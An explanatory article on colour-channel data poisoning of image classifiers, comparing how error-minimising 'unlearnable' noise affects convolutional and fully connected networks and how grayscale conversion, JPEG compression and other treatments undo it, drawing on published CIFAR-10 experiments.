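# Colour-channel data poisoning: why convolutional and fully connected networks differ in vulnerability

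## Convolutional networks, fully connected networks and poisoned training images

Colour-channel data poisoning makes images useless for training a neural network. Someone adds a faint tint to each picture, chosen according to what the picture shows, and a network trained on the tinted pictures then fails to recognise the same kinds of object in ordinary ones. Data poisoning is a branch of machine learning security, but many of the researchers who develop this technique want to protect photographs rather than sabotage networks. The damage appears to depend on the network's architecture, meaning how its units connect to the image and to one another. Most of the argument concerns fully connected and convolutional networks.

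### Images as grids of numbers

A digital colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Each number gives the intensity of its colour at one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The three grids are the image's input channels.

Researchers usually test this kind of poisoning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so each channel holds 1,024 values and the whole image 3,072. The data files list each image's red values first, then the green, then the blue.

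### Fully connected and convolutional layers

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the correct labels.

In a fully connected network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, every unit has its own weight for every input value. On CIFAR-10, that means 3,072 weights for each first-layer unit. The network takes the image as one long list, and Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* points out that this flattening discards which pixels are next to each other. The order of the list makes no difference, so scrambling the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule would leave the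 network's task exactly as hard as before, even though a person would see only static.

A convolutional network (CNN) starts from small filters. A 3 by 3 filter covers a window three pixels wide and three pixels high, in all three colour channels at once, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The network applies these same 27 weights at every position of the image. With $X$ for the image, $K$ for the filter and $u$ for the added constant, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

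$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\;\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\;\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K_{c,a,b}\,X_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}$$

The first sum runs over the channels $c$, so each output adds contributions from red, green and blue. This property is called channel dependence.

Sweeping one filter across an image produces one new grid of numbers. A layer normally has many filters and so produces many grids, called feature maps or feature channels. Feature channels are often confused with input channels, which are the red, green and blue values of the image. Each feature channel is an intermediate result inside the network that records where some learned pattern occurs, and a later layer may have hundreds of them. Someone who poisons an image can change the feature channels only indirectly, by changing the input channels.

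Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a layer needs. A layer of 64 such filters on a colour image has 1,792 adjustable numbers, including constants, regardless of the image's size. On CIFAR-10, if the layer keeps the image's width and height, it produces 64 grids of 1,024 values. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would need about 201 million weights.

### What happens when the image moves

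The saving in weights follows from a stronger property, which is that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Dive into Deep Learning considers a layer that maps a row of eight numbers to another row of eight, with 64 independent weights $W_{i,k}$, and requires that moving the input one place moves the output one place. If the input is all zeros except for a 1 at place $k$, the output is column $k$ of the weight table. If the 1 moves to place $k+1$, the output must be the same column, shifted one place down. So $W_{i+1,k+1} = W_{i,k}$, which means that a weight can depend only on the offset between input and output, and 15 distinct weights remain. If each output may also depend only on the input at its own place and the two beside it, 3 weights remain, and these form a filter. The same reasoning in two dimensions gives the formula above, and on an unbounded grid no other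 kind of linear layer has this property.

Convolutional layers are translation equivariant. If $T_v$ shifts an image by the offset $v$, a layer $f$ is equivariant when $f(T_v X) = T_v f(X)$, so when a whisker moves in the image, the layer's response to it moves by the same offset. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this among the main advantages of convolution, since it lets a network detect a feature regardless of its position. Translation invariance, by contrast, means that the output stays the same when the image shifts, or $f(T_v X) = f(X)$. A classifier should be invariant, because moving a frog to another corner of the picture does not change its class.

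An equivariant network becomes invariant if its last stage discards position. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed a simple way to do this, global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A shift that only rearranges a map's values doesn't change the mean. Earlier CNNs commonly ended in fully connected layers, which reintroduce position because they have separate weights for each one. Global average pooling has since become standard in ResNet, a widely used family of CNNs.

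Real CNNs are only partly translation invariant, and an argument that relies on their invariance has to allow for this. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls the common assumption of full invariance erroneous. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) explains that the problem arises when CNNs shrink their feature maps, as most do, for instance by keeping every second value. Keeping every second value of the row 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, starting from the first, gives 5, 5, 5. If the row shifts by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, and later averaging cannot remove the difference. Chaman and Dokmanić cite a measurement by Azulay and Weiss in which moving the image by a single pixel changed a CNN's output with a probability of 30%. Padding also weakens invariance. A filter at the edge of the image reaches past it, and the network fills the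 gap with zeros or other values. These values mark where the edge is, so a CNN can pick up absolute position from them.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image into square patches, adds a position code to each, and mixes information among them through self-attention. This operation updates each patch using all the others, with weights that depend on the patches' contents. A vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a CNN and must learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

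### Poisoned training data

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas an attacker creates the better-known adversarial example by altering an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong.

Availability poisoning aims to make the trained model perform badly in general. NIST describes an early case in which attackers planted spam messages full of words from legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block ordinary messages. A backdoor is more selective. The poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to any image with the patch and works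 normally on the rest. A backdoor doesn't help people who want to stop their data from improving a model, because the model still works well on clean images.

Poisoners also differ in whether they control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, they can change only the pictures, so a picture of a cat keeps the label "cat". The colour-channel poisoning discussed here is clean-label availability poisoning.

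### Unlearnable examples

Much of the recent work on availability poisoning has a protective purpose. Companies gather training images from the open internet, usually without the consent of the people in them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, mention a private company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without anyone's consent. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, asked whether a person could alter a selfie before uploading it so that it still served as a profile picture but a network could learn nothing from it. An unlearnable example is a training image with a small perturbation intended to have this effect.

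The terminology in this literature is not settled. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "availability attacks", "delusive attacks", "generalization attacks" and "perturbative availability poisons" as names for the same thing. Unlearnable data and availability poisoning are mathematically indistinguishable, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish them by whether the intent is to protect or to sabotage. They also concede that unlearnable data could be used for malicious or anti-competitive ends.

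NIST treats the poisoner as the adversary, but in the protective setting the poisoner is the defender. *Going Grayscale* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls the party that trains on other people's pictures the "exploiter".

Huang and colleagues assume that defenders have full access to their own images but cannot see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or change an image after releasing it. Liu and colleagues assume that the exploiter trains a classifier from scratch with as much computing power as needed. In their main setting, the exploiter has no clean images from another source, so it cannot notice that something is wrong before using the model. An exploiter who knows about the perturbations can filter the images first, and a defender who expects the filter can design the perturbation to survive it.

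Experiments simplify this picture. The standard set-up perturbs the entire training set, although no single defender would own all of it. It also trains the network from scratch, but *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often start from a network already trained on other images.

### Measuring a poison

The clean image is $x$, the perturbation is $\delta$, and the defender releases the image $x' = x + \delta$. To keep $\delta$ hard to see, researchers limit the change to any single value to a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), usually 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and often written as 8/255. A red value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128. Huang and colleagues adopt the view from earlier work on adversarial examples that people cannot perceive changes of this size, so the bound is more a convention of the field than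 a measured limit of human vision.

The bound applies to each of the 3,072 values separately and doesn't restrict how the changes relate to one another. It allows a colour shift, a perturbation that changes the colour channels by different amounts but varies little from place to place, such as raising every red value by 8 and lowering every blue value by 8. It also allows a spatial perturbation, whose values vary from pixel to pixel in a pattern, such as raising some pixels by 8 and lowering their neighbours by 8. The two can have the same size under the bound.

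Class-wise noise applies the same perturbation to every image in a class, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten, while sample-wise noise gives each image its own. Class-wise noise is easier to make but also easier to undo. Yu and colleagues note that an exploiter who obtains the original of just one protected image can subtract it from the protected version to reveal the noise on every image in that class.

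Most methods need a network, called the surrogate, to craft the perturbation. The network that later trains on the perturbed images is called the victim. A defender cannot know what an exploiter, such as a company scraping faces, will train, so the surrogate and victim will often have different architectures. A useful poison therefore has to transfer from one to the other.

The measure of success is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the victim model classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

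### Shortcuts and the convolutional question

Such a small change can matter because nothing makes a network rely on the cues a person would use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, because most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can classify most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. An attacker can create a shortcut deliberately by poisoning the training data. If every training picture of a frog has a trace of extra red, redness predicts the label "frog" throughout training but not in the clean pictures that the network sees afterwards.

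Any network that receives the three colour channels can use a cue like that. Yet Liu and colleagues reported that noise made on a fully connected network harms CNNs, while noise made on CNNs does not harm a fully connected network. They conjectured that channel dependence and translation invariance make colour an especially easy shortcut for CNNs. This leaves open whether convolution itself creates the weakness or whether the asymmetry comes from the particular poisons and networks they compared.

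## How noise optimised against a convolutional network becomes a colour shift

Huang and colleagues make images unlearnable with error-minimising noise, which is optimised only to make the training images easier to classify. The method's formula does not refer to colour, but with a CNN as surrogate, the optimisation produces mostly colour shifts.

### Minimising the same loss twice

Ideally, a defender would choose the noise that leaves the trained network with the highest loss on clean test images. But testing one candidate would mean training a network from start to finish, and the defender would also need to know how each pixel change affects the outcome. Yu and colleagues call this problem intractable for deep networks.

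Huang and colleagues solve an easier one. Training changes a network's weights only while there is loss to reduce, so noise that brings the training loss close to zero should leave the network with nothing to learn from the picture itself. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label and $\delta_i$ is its noise. The surrogate $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inner minimum is over noise within the bound $\varepsilon$, and the outer one is over the surrogate's weights. The objective is called min-min because both steps lower the same loss. It does not include accuracy on clean images, which the defender is counting on to fall as a side effect.

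The method approximates the two minima by alternating between them. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, with the settings that Huang and colleagues chose, it runs as follows:

```
start with random weights θ and random noise δ_i for every image
repeat:
    10 times:
        take a batch of images with their current noise
        update θ by one gradient step that lowers the loss
    for every training image i, 20 times:
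        g ← gradient of the loss with respect to δ_i
        δ_i ← δ_i − α · sign(g)          (α = ε/10)
        clip every value of δ_i to the range −ε to +ε
until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images
```

In the first half of each round, the surrogate trains briefly on the noisy images. Its weights then stay fixed while the noise changes. At each step, each of an image's 3,072 values moves by 0.8, on a scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient's sign gives this direction, and its size has no effect. Clipping then limits the total change to 8 in either direction. Twenty steps of 0.8 add up to 16, enough to move a value from one end of the allowed range to the other. The noise carries over into the next round, where the surrogate trains on it again. For class-wise noise, the process stops earlier, once the error falls below 10%.

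Each round trains the surrogate much less than it optimises the noise. The surrogate's ten updates, with batches of 128 images, a common size, cover less than 3% of the training set. Changing the noise takes 20 gradients for each of 50,000 images, a million in all. The noise can therefore adapt to whatever the surrogate responds to at that moment, even though the surrogate gets little training in recognising objects such as frogs.

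This could lead to a tint. Suppose the random starting weights happen to make extra red slightly raise the score for "frog". The noise step then adds red to the frog pictures. Red now predicts "frog" in the training data, so the next ten updates strengthen the surrogate's response to it, and the following noise step adds red more consistently. This feedback would also explain how noise made separately for each image could end up similar across a class. Because every step has the same size, a colour shift appears whenever the gradient has the same sign at most pixels of a channel.

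In Yu and colleagues' tests, the CNN ResNet-18 reached 94.69% accuracy on clean test images after normal training, but only 19.93% after training on images with error-minimising noise added. Making the noise took about an hour on one graphics processor.

### Noise from the two kinds of surrogate

In *Going Grayscale*, Liu and colleagues magnified the noise to make it visible. They found that noise optimised against a CNN surrogate varied little across the image but differed greatly between the three colour channels.

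Splitting each channel of the noise into its average and a remainder makes this description more exact:

$$\delta_{c,i,j} = \bar{\delta}_c + r_{c,i,j}$$

The average $\bar{\delta}_c$ is called the DC component in signal processing. In a pure colour shift, the remainder $r$ is zero everywhere and the three averages differ. The noise Liu and colleagues displayed is close to this but has some remainder. Grayscale filtering, which removes differences between the channels, undoes most of the noise's effect.

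They then ran the same optimisation with an MLP as surrogate, and the noise for the same three CIFAR-10 photographs now had complex spatial patterns. Since the objective had not changed, the surrogate must somehow account for the difference. However, the comparison is by eye and covers only three photographs.

Liu and colleagues call the CNN-made noise "lazy" because it is mostly colour when it could contain far richer patterns. One possible reason is that the optimisation always works on the same fixed images. To test this, they randomly cropped and flipped the images while making the noise. The noise was still mostly colour, and CNNs trained on it scored 23.42% on clean images, compared with 24.47% for noise made without cropping and flipping. Enlarging the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels didn't change the colour pattern either.

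### Early and late surrogates

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) attribute the colour to how long the surrogate has trained. They compared the noise from 12 poisoning methods by its spatial frequency, which is high when values change sharply from one pixel to the next and low when they change gradually across the image. A uniform colour shift has a frequency of zero.

Five of the methods, including error-minimising noise, use a surrogate at an early stage of training. Their noise has low spatial frequency and large differences between colour channels. Four methods use a fully trained surrogate and produce fine, high-frequency noise. The other three have no surrogate, so their designers directly choose large blocks, a fine texture, or a single-pixel change.

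Hypocritical perturbations lower the loss on the correct label, as error-minimising noise does, but they are optimised against a surrogate that has finished training and no longer changes. The resulting noise is high-frequency and a much weaker poison. ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise still reached 71.54% accuracy on clean images, against 21.05% for error-minimising noise in the same experiment. Fully trained surrogates can also produce strong poisons, as two other methods that use them brought accuracy below 10%, though these do not aim for a low loss on the correct label.

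The 12 methods differ in many ways besides the surrogate's training stage, so Liu, Zhao and Larson also ran a more controlled test. They optimised noise against versions of the surrogate from epochs 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Noise optimised against later versions had a higher spatial frequency, whether it was meant to lower or raise the loss, and under two different limits on its size. The surrogate's training stage is therefore much more likely than the objective to determine the frequency, although the evidence is again pictures.

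They attribute the trend to the frequency principle, the tendency of deep networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency ones. Noise optimised against a network early in training would then pick up low-frequency patterns because the network has learned little else.

This argument uses "frequency" to mean both how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, which is the principle's meaning, and how quickly an image's values change from pixel to pixel. These can differ. For example, a unit can detect a fine checkerboard by adding the values on the white squares and subtracting those on the black ones. Its output is a simple linear function of the input, but the checkerboard has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold. The two meanings may be linked in photographs because most of the variation in photographs is at low spatial frequencies,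 and gradient descent tends to fit directions of large variation first. The epoch test does not depend on this explanation being right.

The frequency principle also does not easily explain ShortcutGen, another of the five methods with early surrogates. Its surrogate keeps its random starting weights throughout, so it has not fitted any frequencies, yet the noise still has low spatial frequency and strong colour differences. The pattern might come from the untrained surrogate or from a second network that ShortcutGen trains to generate the noise.

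In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that existing poisons depend mainly on high frequencies. They passed poisoned images through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, before training on them, and much of the damage disappeared for several poisons. But their figures for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 don't fit the general claim. Filtering raised ResNet-18's clean test accuracy only from 16.42% to 23.56%, compared with 90.41% for filtered images without any poison. Most of the poison's effect must therefore lie in the frequencies that the filter keeps, which include any uniform tint. The results are more mixed on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where filtering raised accuracy from 3.95% to 28.64%, compared with 63.20% for filtered clean images.

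### Linear separability

A tint and a fine texture look nothing alike, but Yu and colleagues found that noise of both kinds carries the label in a very simple form. They collected noise from four methods, gave each piece the label of the image it came from, and fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. Such a classifier computes a score for each class $k$,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot \delta + b_k$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Data are linearly separable if some choice of the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ gets every label right. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% of the noise from every other method. On clean images, the same kind of classifier managed 49.9%.

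To test whether separability was enough to make a poison, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without a surrogate. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around that corner, one for every image in the class. Each coordinate of a point became an 8 by 8 patch of noise, which typically changed pixel values by about 6 on the scale of 0 to 255. The noise took less than three seconds to generate. ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean images, so this noise did more damage than their error-minimising noise.

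They conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a successful poison, but another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. When they left out the patches and gave every pixel its own value, the trained networks kept high accuracy on clean images. The training included the usual random cropping and flipping, which move the values to new places. A rule tied to exact positions then stops working, but an 8 by 8 patch still largely overlaps itself after a small shift, and a uniform tint hardly changes. Colour therefore has an advantage that does not show up when a linear classifier is fitted to unmoved noise.

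Noise doesn't have to be linearly separable to work as a poison, either. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear fit on autoregressive noise, a fine texture built by sliding a small filter over the image. The classifier fitted only 39.58% of the noise, compared with 53.88% of the clean images. Yet in Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests, this noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.28%. A small filter can detect a local texture wherever it occurs, even if no weighted sum of fixed pixels can. For a CNN, it therefore matters more whether the filters can easily detect the noise than whether the noise is linearly separable.

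Still, linear separability describes most of the known poisons and has helped researchers make new ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses only linear classifiers as surrogates. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) argues that networks attend more to noise when its classes are further apart than those of error-minimising noise. However, the argument relies on two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances.

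### Speed of learning

The frog is still in the picture after poisoning, so a network could in principle learn both the frog and the tint, but the usual loss function discourages this. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to that class's score is $p - 1$. The derivative is −0.4 at $p = 0.6$, where training still pushes the score up fairly hard, but only −0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once the network can answer correctly and confidently from the tint alone, training does very little to make it learn anything else. A cue that the network learns early can therefore prevent it from learning cues that take longer.

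Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues looked for this pattern across 25 poisons on CIFAR-10 in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022). They trained ResNet-18 on each poison for 100 epochs and noted when the training loss first fell below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct class. They compared this with the highest accuracy on clean test images at any point in training. Poisons that reached the loss threshold sooner had lower peak accuracy.

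Measuring peak rather than final accuracy matters here because the two can differ widely. One poison, made by raising the loss of a fully trained surrogate, left the network with 8.15% accuracy at the end of training, the lowest of all 25. But the network had reached 57.30% earlier, so an exploiter with some clean images for checking progress could have stopped there. Sample-wise error-minimising noise ended at 32.83%, with a peak of only 33.77%. Fast learning thus goes with damage that an exploiter can't avoid by stopping early, and is a weaker guide to final accuracy. The 25 poisons also differ in more than how fast the network learns them, so the correlation alone cannot establish that speed causes the damage.

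Liu, Zhao and Larson made a more direct comparison by adding error-minimising noise and, to the same images, high-frequency noise from a fully trained surrogate. The network could have used either to predict the labels, but it quickly reached high accuracy only on the error-minimising noise.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found that such a network learns little else. They froze all but the last layer of poisoned networks and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images, so that it could use any useful features the frozen layers had learned. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, this gave at most 39.56% accuracy, barely above the 35.97% from a network with random weights. A poison made with a fully trained surrogate gave 69.99%, so the network trained on it had learned a good deal about the images despite failing the ordinary test.

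Dividing the image into four square patches, each with its own random colour, makes a stronger poison than a uniform tint with one colour per class. Among the 25 poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, the uniform tint was one of the weaker ones, with a peak test accuracy of 75.83%. The four patches brought the peak down to 24.51%, the lowest in the study.

The uniform version was weak at least partly because it had too few colours. Each colour channel took one of two values, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colours were possible for ten classes. At least two classes had to share a colour, and random choice gives about six different colours on average. Four patches allow 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The result therefore doesn't show that colour is a poor shortcut. Error-minimising noise doesn't have this limit, because it can set a channel to any value within the bound and add a little spatial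 variation.

### The fully connected surrogate

Linear separability helps explain why the noise works, but not why it takes the form of a colour shift, because a linear classifier has a separate weight for every input value and can detect a fixed spatial pattern as easily as a tint. The best available explanation for the colour shift is the surrogate's early stage of training, and the evidence for that comes from CNNs.

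The MLP results don't fit well with the idea that networks early in training generally favour low frequencies. Liu and colleagues made the MLP noise with the same alternating procedure and the same brief bouts of training that they used for the convolutional network. The MLP should therefore also have produced smooth noise, but it produced complex spatial patterns.

The MLP may not have been young in the relevant sense. It classifies only 48.66% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against more than 90% for the CNNs, and may have needed many more rounds before its error fell below the stopping threshold. One hint of this is that an exploiter training a CNN on data with the MLP-made noise can avoid much of the damage by stopping early, as is also true of noise from a fully trained CNN. Alternatively, the MLP's separate weights for every pixel may favour spatial patterns however briefly it trains.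 Optimising noise against an MLP at epochs 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 would help separate these explanations.

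## Removing colour to test what carries the poison

Magnified pictures of error-minimising noise suggest that its colour makes it harmful, but a network might rely on faint detail that the eye misses. Removing the colour is a better test. If colour carries the poison, a CNN trained on grayscale versions of the poisoned images should do about as well as one trained on clean images.

The test makes sense only if removing colour does little harm to accuracy by itself. *Going Grayscale* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.58% accuracy in colour and 93.04% in grayscale. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, where Liu, Zhao and Larson measured 77.44% in colour and 71.79% in grayscale, but it is still small compared with the damage a poison does.

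### What grayscale conversion leaves behind

Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's three values with one weighted sum and copies it into all three channels, so that the network's input keeps its usual format. The same weighted sum applies to the noise:

$$\delta_{\text{gray}} = 0.299\,\delta_R + 0.587\,\delta_G + 0.114\,\delta_B$$

If a colour shift raises red by 8 and lowers blue by 8 at every pixel, the converted image is brighter by about 1.5. The filter therefore removes all differences between the channels but usually leaves a small, uniform change in brightness.

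Brightness alone seems to be a poor shortcut. Liu, Zhao and Larson copied the red channel of images with error-minimising noise into all three channels, which keeps the whole red shift as a change in brightness. ResNet-18 trained on these images still reached 86.60% accuracy on clean images. Copying only green or only blue gave 86.73% and 87.91%, and standard grayscale conversion gave 93.01%. One likely reason is that photographs differ in brightness by much more than 8, while their three channels tend to rise and fall together, so a small difference between channels is easier to detect. A single channel also gives the network only one number for separating ten classes.

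The noise that remains as brightness after grayscale conversion may matter more when the network has less to distinguish. When Liu, Zhao and Larson poisoned only the car photographs in CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean cars fell to 0.10%, and grayscale conversion raised it only to 48.60%. With one class poisoned, the network can identify a car from any trace of noise and doesn't need to tell ten tints apart.

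### Grayscale compared with other treatments

With all ten classes poisoned, grayscale conversion undid most of the damage. Liu and colleagues compared it with three other treatments on CIFAR-10, using sample-wise error-minimising noise:

| Treatment during training | Accuracy after clean training data | Accuracy after poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.58% | 24.47% |
| Mixup | 93.32% | 51.01% |
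| Reduction to 2 bits per channel | 89.12% | 41.65% |
| Adversarial training | 85.30% | 84.75% |
| Grayscale | 93.04% | 90.06% |

Grayscale conversion gave the highest accuracy on poisoned data, about three points below its accuracy on clean data. Nearly all of this noise's effect must therefore depend on differences between the colour channels.

The other three treatments provide less evidence about colour. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. Averaging a reddish frog with a bluish truck also averages their tints, in the same proportions as the labels, so the tint still predicts the mixed label. This makes the tints weaker and more varied but does not remove them.

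Reducing the bit depth to 2 bits leaves four possible values per channel, for instance 0, 85, 170 and 255. A shift of 8 then changes a pixel only if it pushes the value past the midpoint between two levels. In an image whose values are spread evenly, about 9% of pixels would cross a midpoint and jump by 85, so the channel's average would still move by about 8. In a real image, the movement depends on how many pixels lie near a midpoint. The tint becomes unreliable but doesn't disappear, which fits the partial recovery. With 4 bits, the levels are closer together and the filter did not help, leaving accuracy at 22.92%.

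Liu and colleagues count the recovery at 2 bits as support for the colour explanation. But reducing images to 2 bits also weakens other kinds of noise. In Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests, it raised accuracy from 3.85% to 47.43% on data poisoned with self-ensemble protection, a fine texture optimised against several saved stages of a surrogate model's training.

At every training step, adversarial training changes each image in the way that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the result. If the allowed change is as large as the poison, it can cancel or reverse a tint, so the tint stops predicting the label. It can do the same to a texture of that size, so the success of adversarial training doesn't show which cue carries the poison. Measured against its own clean baseline, adversarial training removed the poison more completely than grayscale conversion did. However,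 it lowers accuracy on clean data by nine points and takes about seven times as long as training on filtered images.

Grayscale conversion also works when the exploiter has some clean images. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on a clean 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 63.89% accuracy. Adding another 30% of the training set raised this to 89.26% if the extra images were clean, but only to about 67% if they were poisoned. In grayscale, accuracy was 87.95% with the clean extra images and about 87.4% with the poisoned ones.

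### Noise without colour

A defender who expects grayscale conversion can use noise without colour. To make this version, called ULEO-Gray, Liu and colleagues repeated the optimisation with a surrogate that saw only grayscale images, and they forced the noise to have the same value in all three channels at each pixel. A network trained on the result scored 43.34% without grayscale filtering and 44.67% with it. The noise had no colour for the filter to remove, but the poison was much weaker than the original.

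ULEO-GrayAugs adds random cropping and flipping of the photographs during the optimisation. The noise stays in place while the picture under it moves, so the noise has to work regardless of what it covers. Its spatial patterns became more complex, and accuracy fell to 25.98% without grayscale filtering and 24.98% with it, about as low as for the original colour noise. When the noise could still use colour, cropping and flipping did not make it resistant to grayscale conversion, which restored accuracy to 91.47%.

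This poison therefore works easily through colour but does not require it. Even the augmentation may be unnecessary. When Liu, Zhao and Larson included grayscale conversion in the optimisation, the noise limited accuracy to 17.81% without the filter and 16.60% with it.

Removing colour almost completely disabled one poison. Liu, Zhao and Larson took Yu and colleagues' linearly separable noise, made its three channels equal, and enlarged its patches from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16, leaving four per image. Networks trained on this noise reached 93.01% accuracy without any filter. By contrast, the strongest of the 25 poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared used four patches of random colour. The coloured version had a looser limit on the size of the noise, so colour may not explain the whole difference, but the result again suggests that coarse brightness patterns are poor shortcuts.

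### Which poisons survive grayscale and JPEG

Liu, Zhao and Larson applied the same filter to 12 poisons on CIFAR-10, and also tested strong JPEG compression (quality 10 out of 100). The poisons included DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the noise, as ShortcutGen does, and NTGA, which replaces the surrogate with a mathematical approximation of one. Robust error-minimising noise is built to withstand adversarial training. TensorClog is designed to make the training gradients vanish, and targeted adversarial poisoning pushes each image towards a wrong class.

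| Poison | Surrogate | No filter | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% |
| DeepConfuse | Early | 16.30% | 93.07% | 81.84% |
| NTGA | Early | 42.46% | 74.32% | 69.49% |
| Error-minimising | Early | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| Robust error-minimising | Early | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% |
| ShortcutGen | Early | 33.05% | 86.42% | 79.49% |
| TensorClog | Fully trained | 88.70% | 79.75% | 85.29% |
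| Hypocritical | Fully trained | 71.54% | 61.86% | 85.45% |
| Targeted adversarial | Fully trained | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
| Self-ensemble protection | Fully trained | 3.85% | 3.57% | 84.37% |
| Linearly separable patches | None | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% |
| Autoregressive | None | 13.28% | 34.04% | 85.15% |
| Single pixel | None | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% |

Grayscale conversion restored much of the accuracy for the coloured patches and the five colour-heavy poisons with early surrogates. It did not help against the four poisons with fully trained surrogates and made two of them more harmful, perhaps because it removes real information about the objects but leaves the poison's texture intact.

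JPEG compression doesn't divide the poisons in this way, since it restored accuracy for nearly every harmful one. Liu, Zhao and Larson include it mainly to remove fine textures, but at quality 10 it also damages tints. JPEG separates brightness from colour, cuts each into 8 by 8 blocks, and represents each block as an average and a set of increasingly fine patterns. It then rounds these values, more coarsely at lower quality. With the standard rounding tables, a block's average colour moves in steps of about 10.6 at quality 10, which is more than the 8 that the poison may add. The steps shrink to about 2.1 at quality 50 and 0.4 at quality 90. Accuracy with error-minimising noise also falls as quality rises, from 81.50% at quality 10 to 54.22% at quality 50 and 21.98% at quality 90. Recovery under strong JPEG compression is therefore not evidence that a poison consists of fine detail.

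Milder compression can still help an exploiter. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), JPEG at quality 75 raised accuracy by 38% on average across four kinds of poison.

### Different results for the same noise

Studies disagree on whether grayscale conversion defeats error-minimising noise. Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, report only 69.29% accuracy after the conversion, while Liu and colleagues found 90.06%. Both used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a bound of 8. Meng and colleagues got 92.80% with clean grayscale images, so the conversion was not destroying useful information. Chance is not a good explanation for the gap, because Liu and colleagues' result had a standard deviation of only 3.51 points over five runs.

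Training length could explain some of the gap. Meng and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data with batches of 128, and a longer run gives a network more time to learn what remains of the poison. But in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained for 80 passes and still recovered 89.09%.

The noise itself probably differed. Meng and colleagues made their own from the public code, and without a filter it reduced accuracy to 10.10%, the level of random guessing, compared with 24.47% for Liu, Zhao and Larson. With JPEG compression at quality 50, accuracy recovered to 87.82%, compared with 54.22% for Liu and colleagues. Noise that is easier to remove with moderate JPEG compression and harder to remove with grayscale conversion probably contains more fine pattern and less uniform tint. If so, the same method can produce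 different mixtures of the two, and a grayscale result for one batch of noise may not hold for another.

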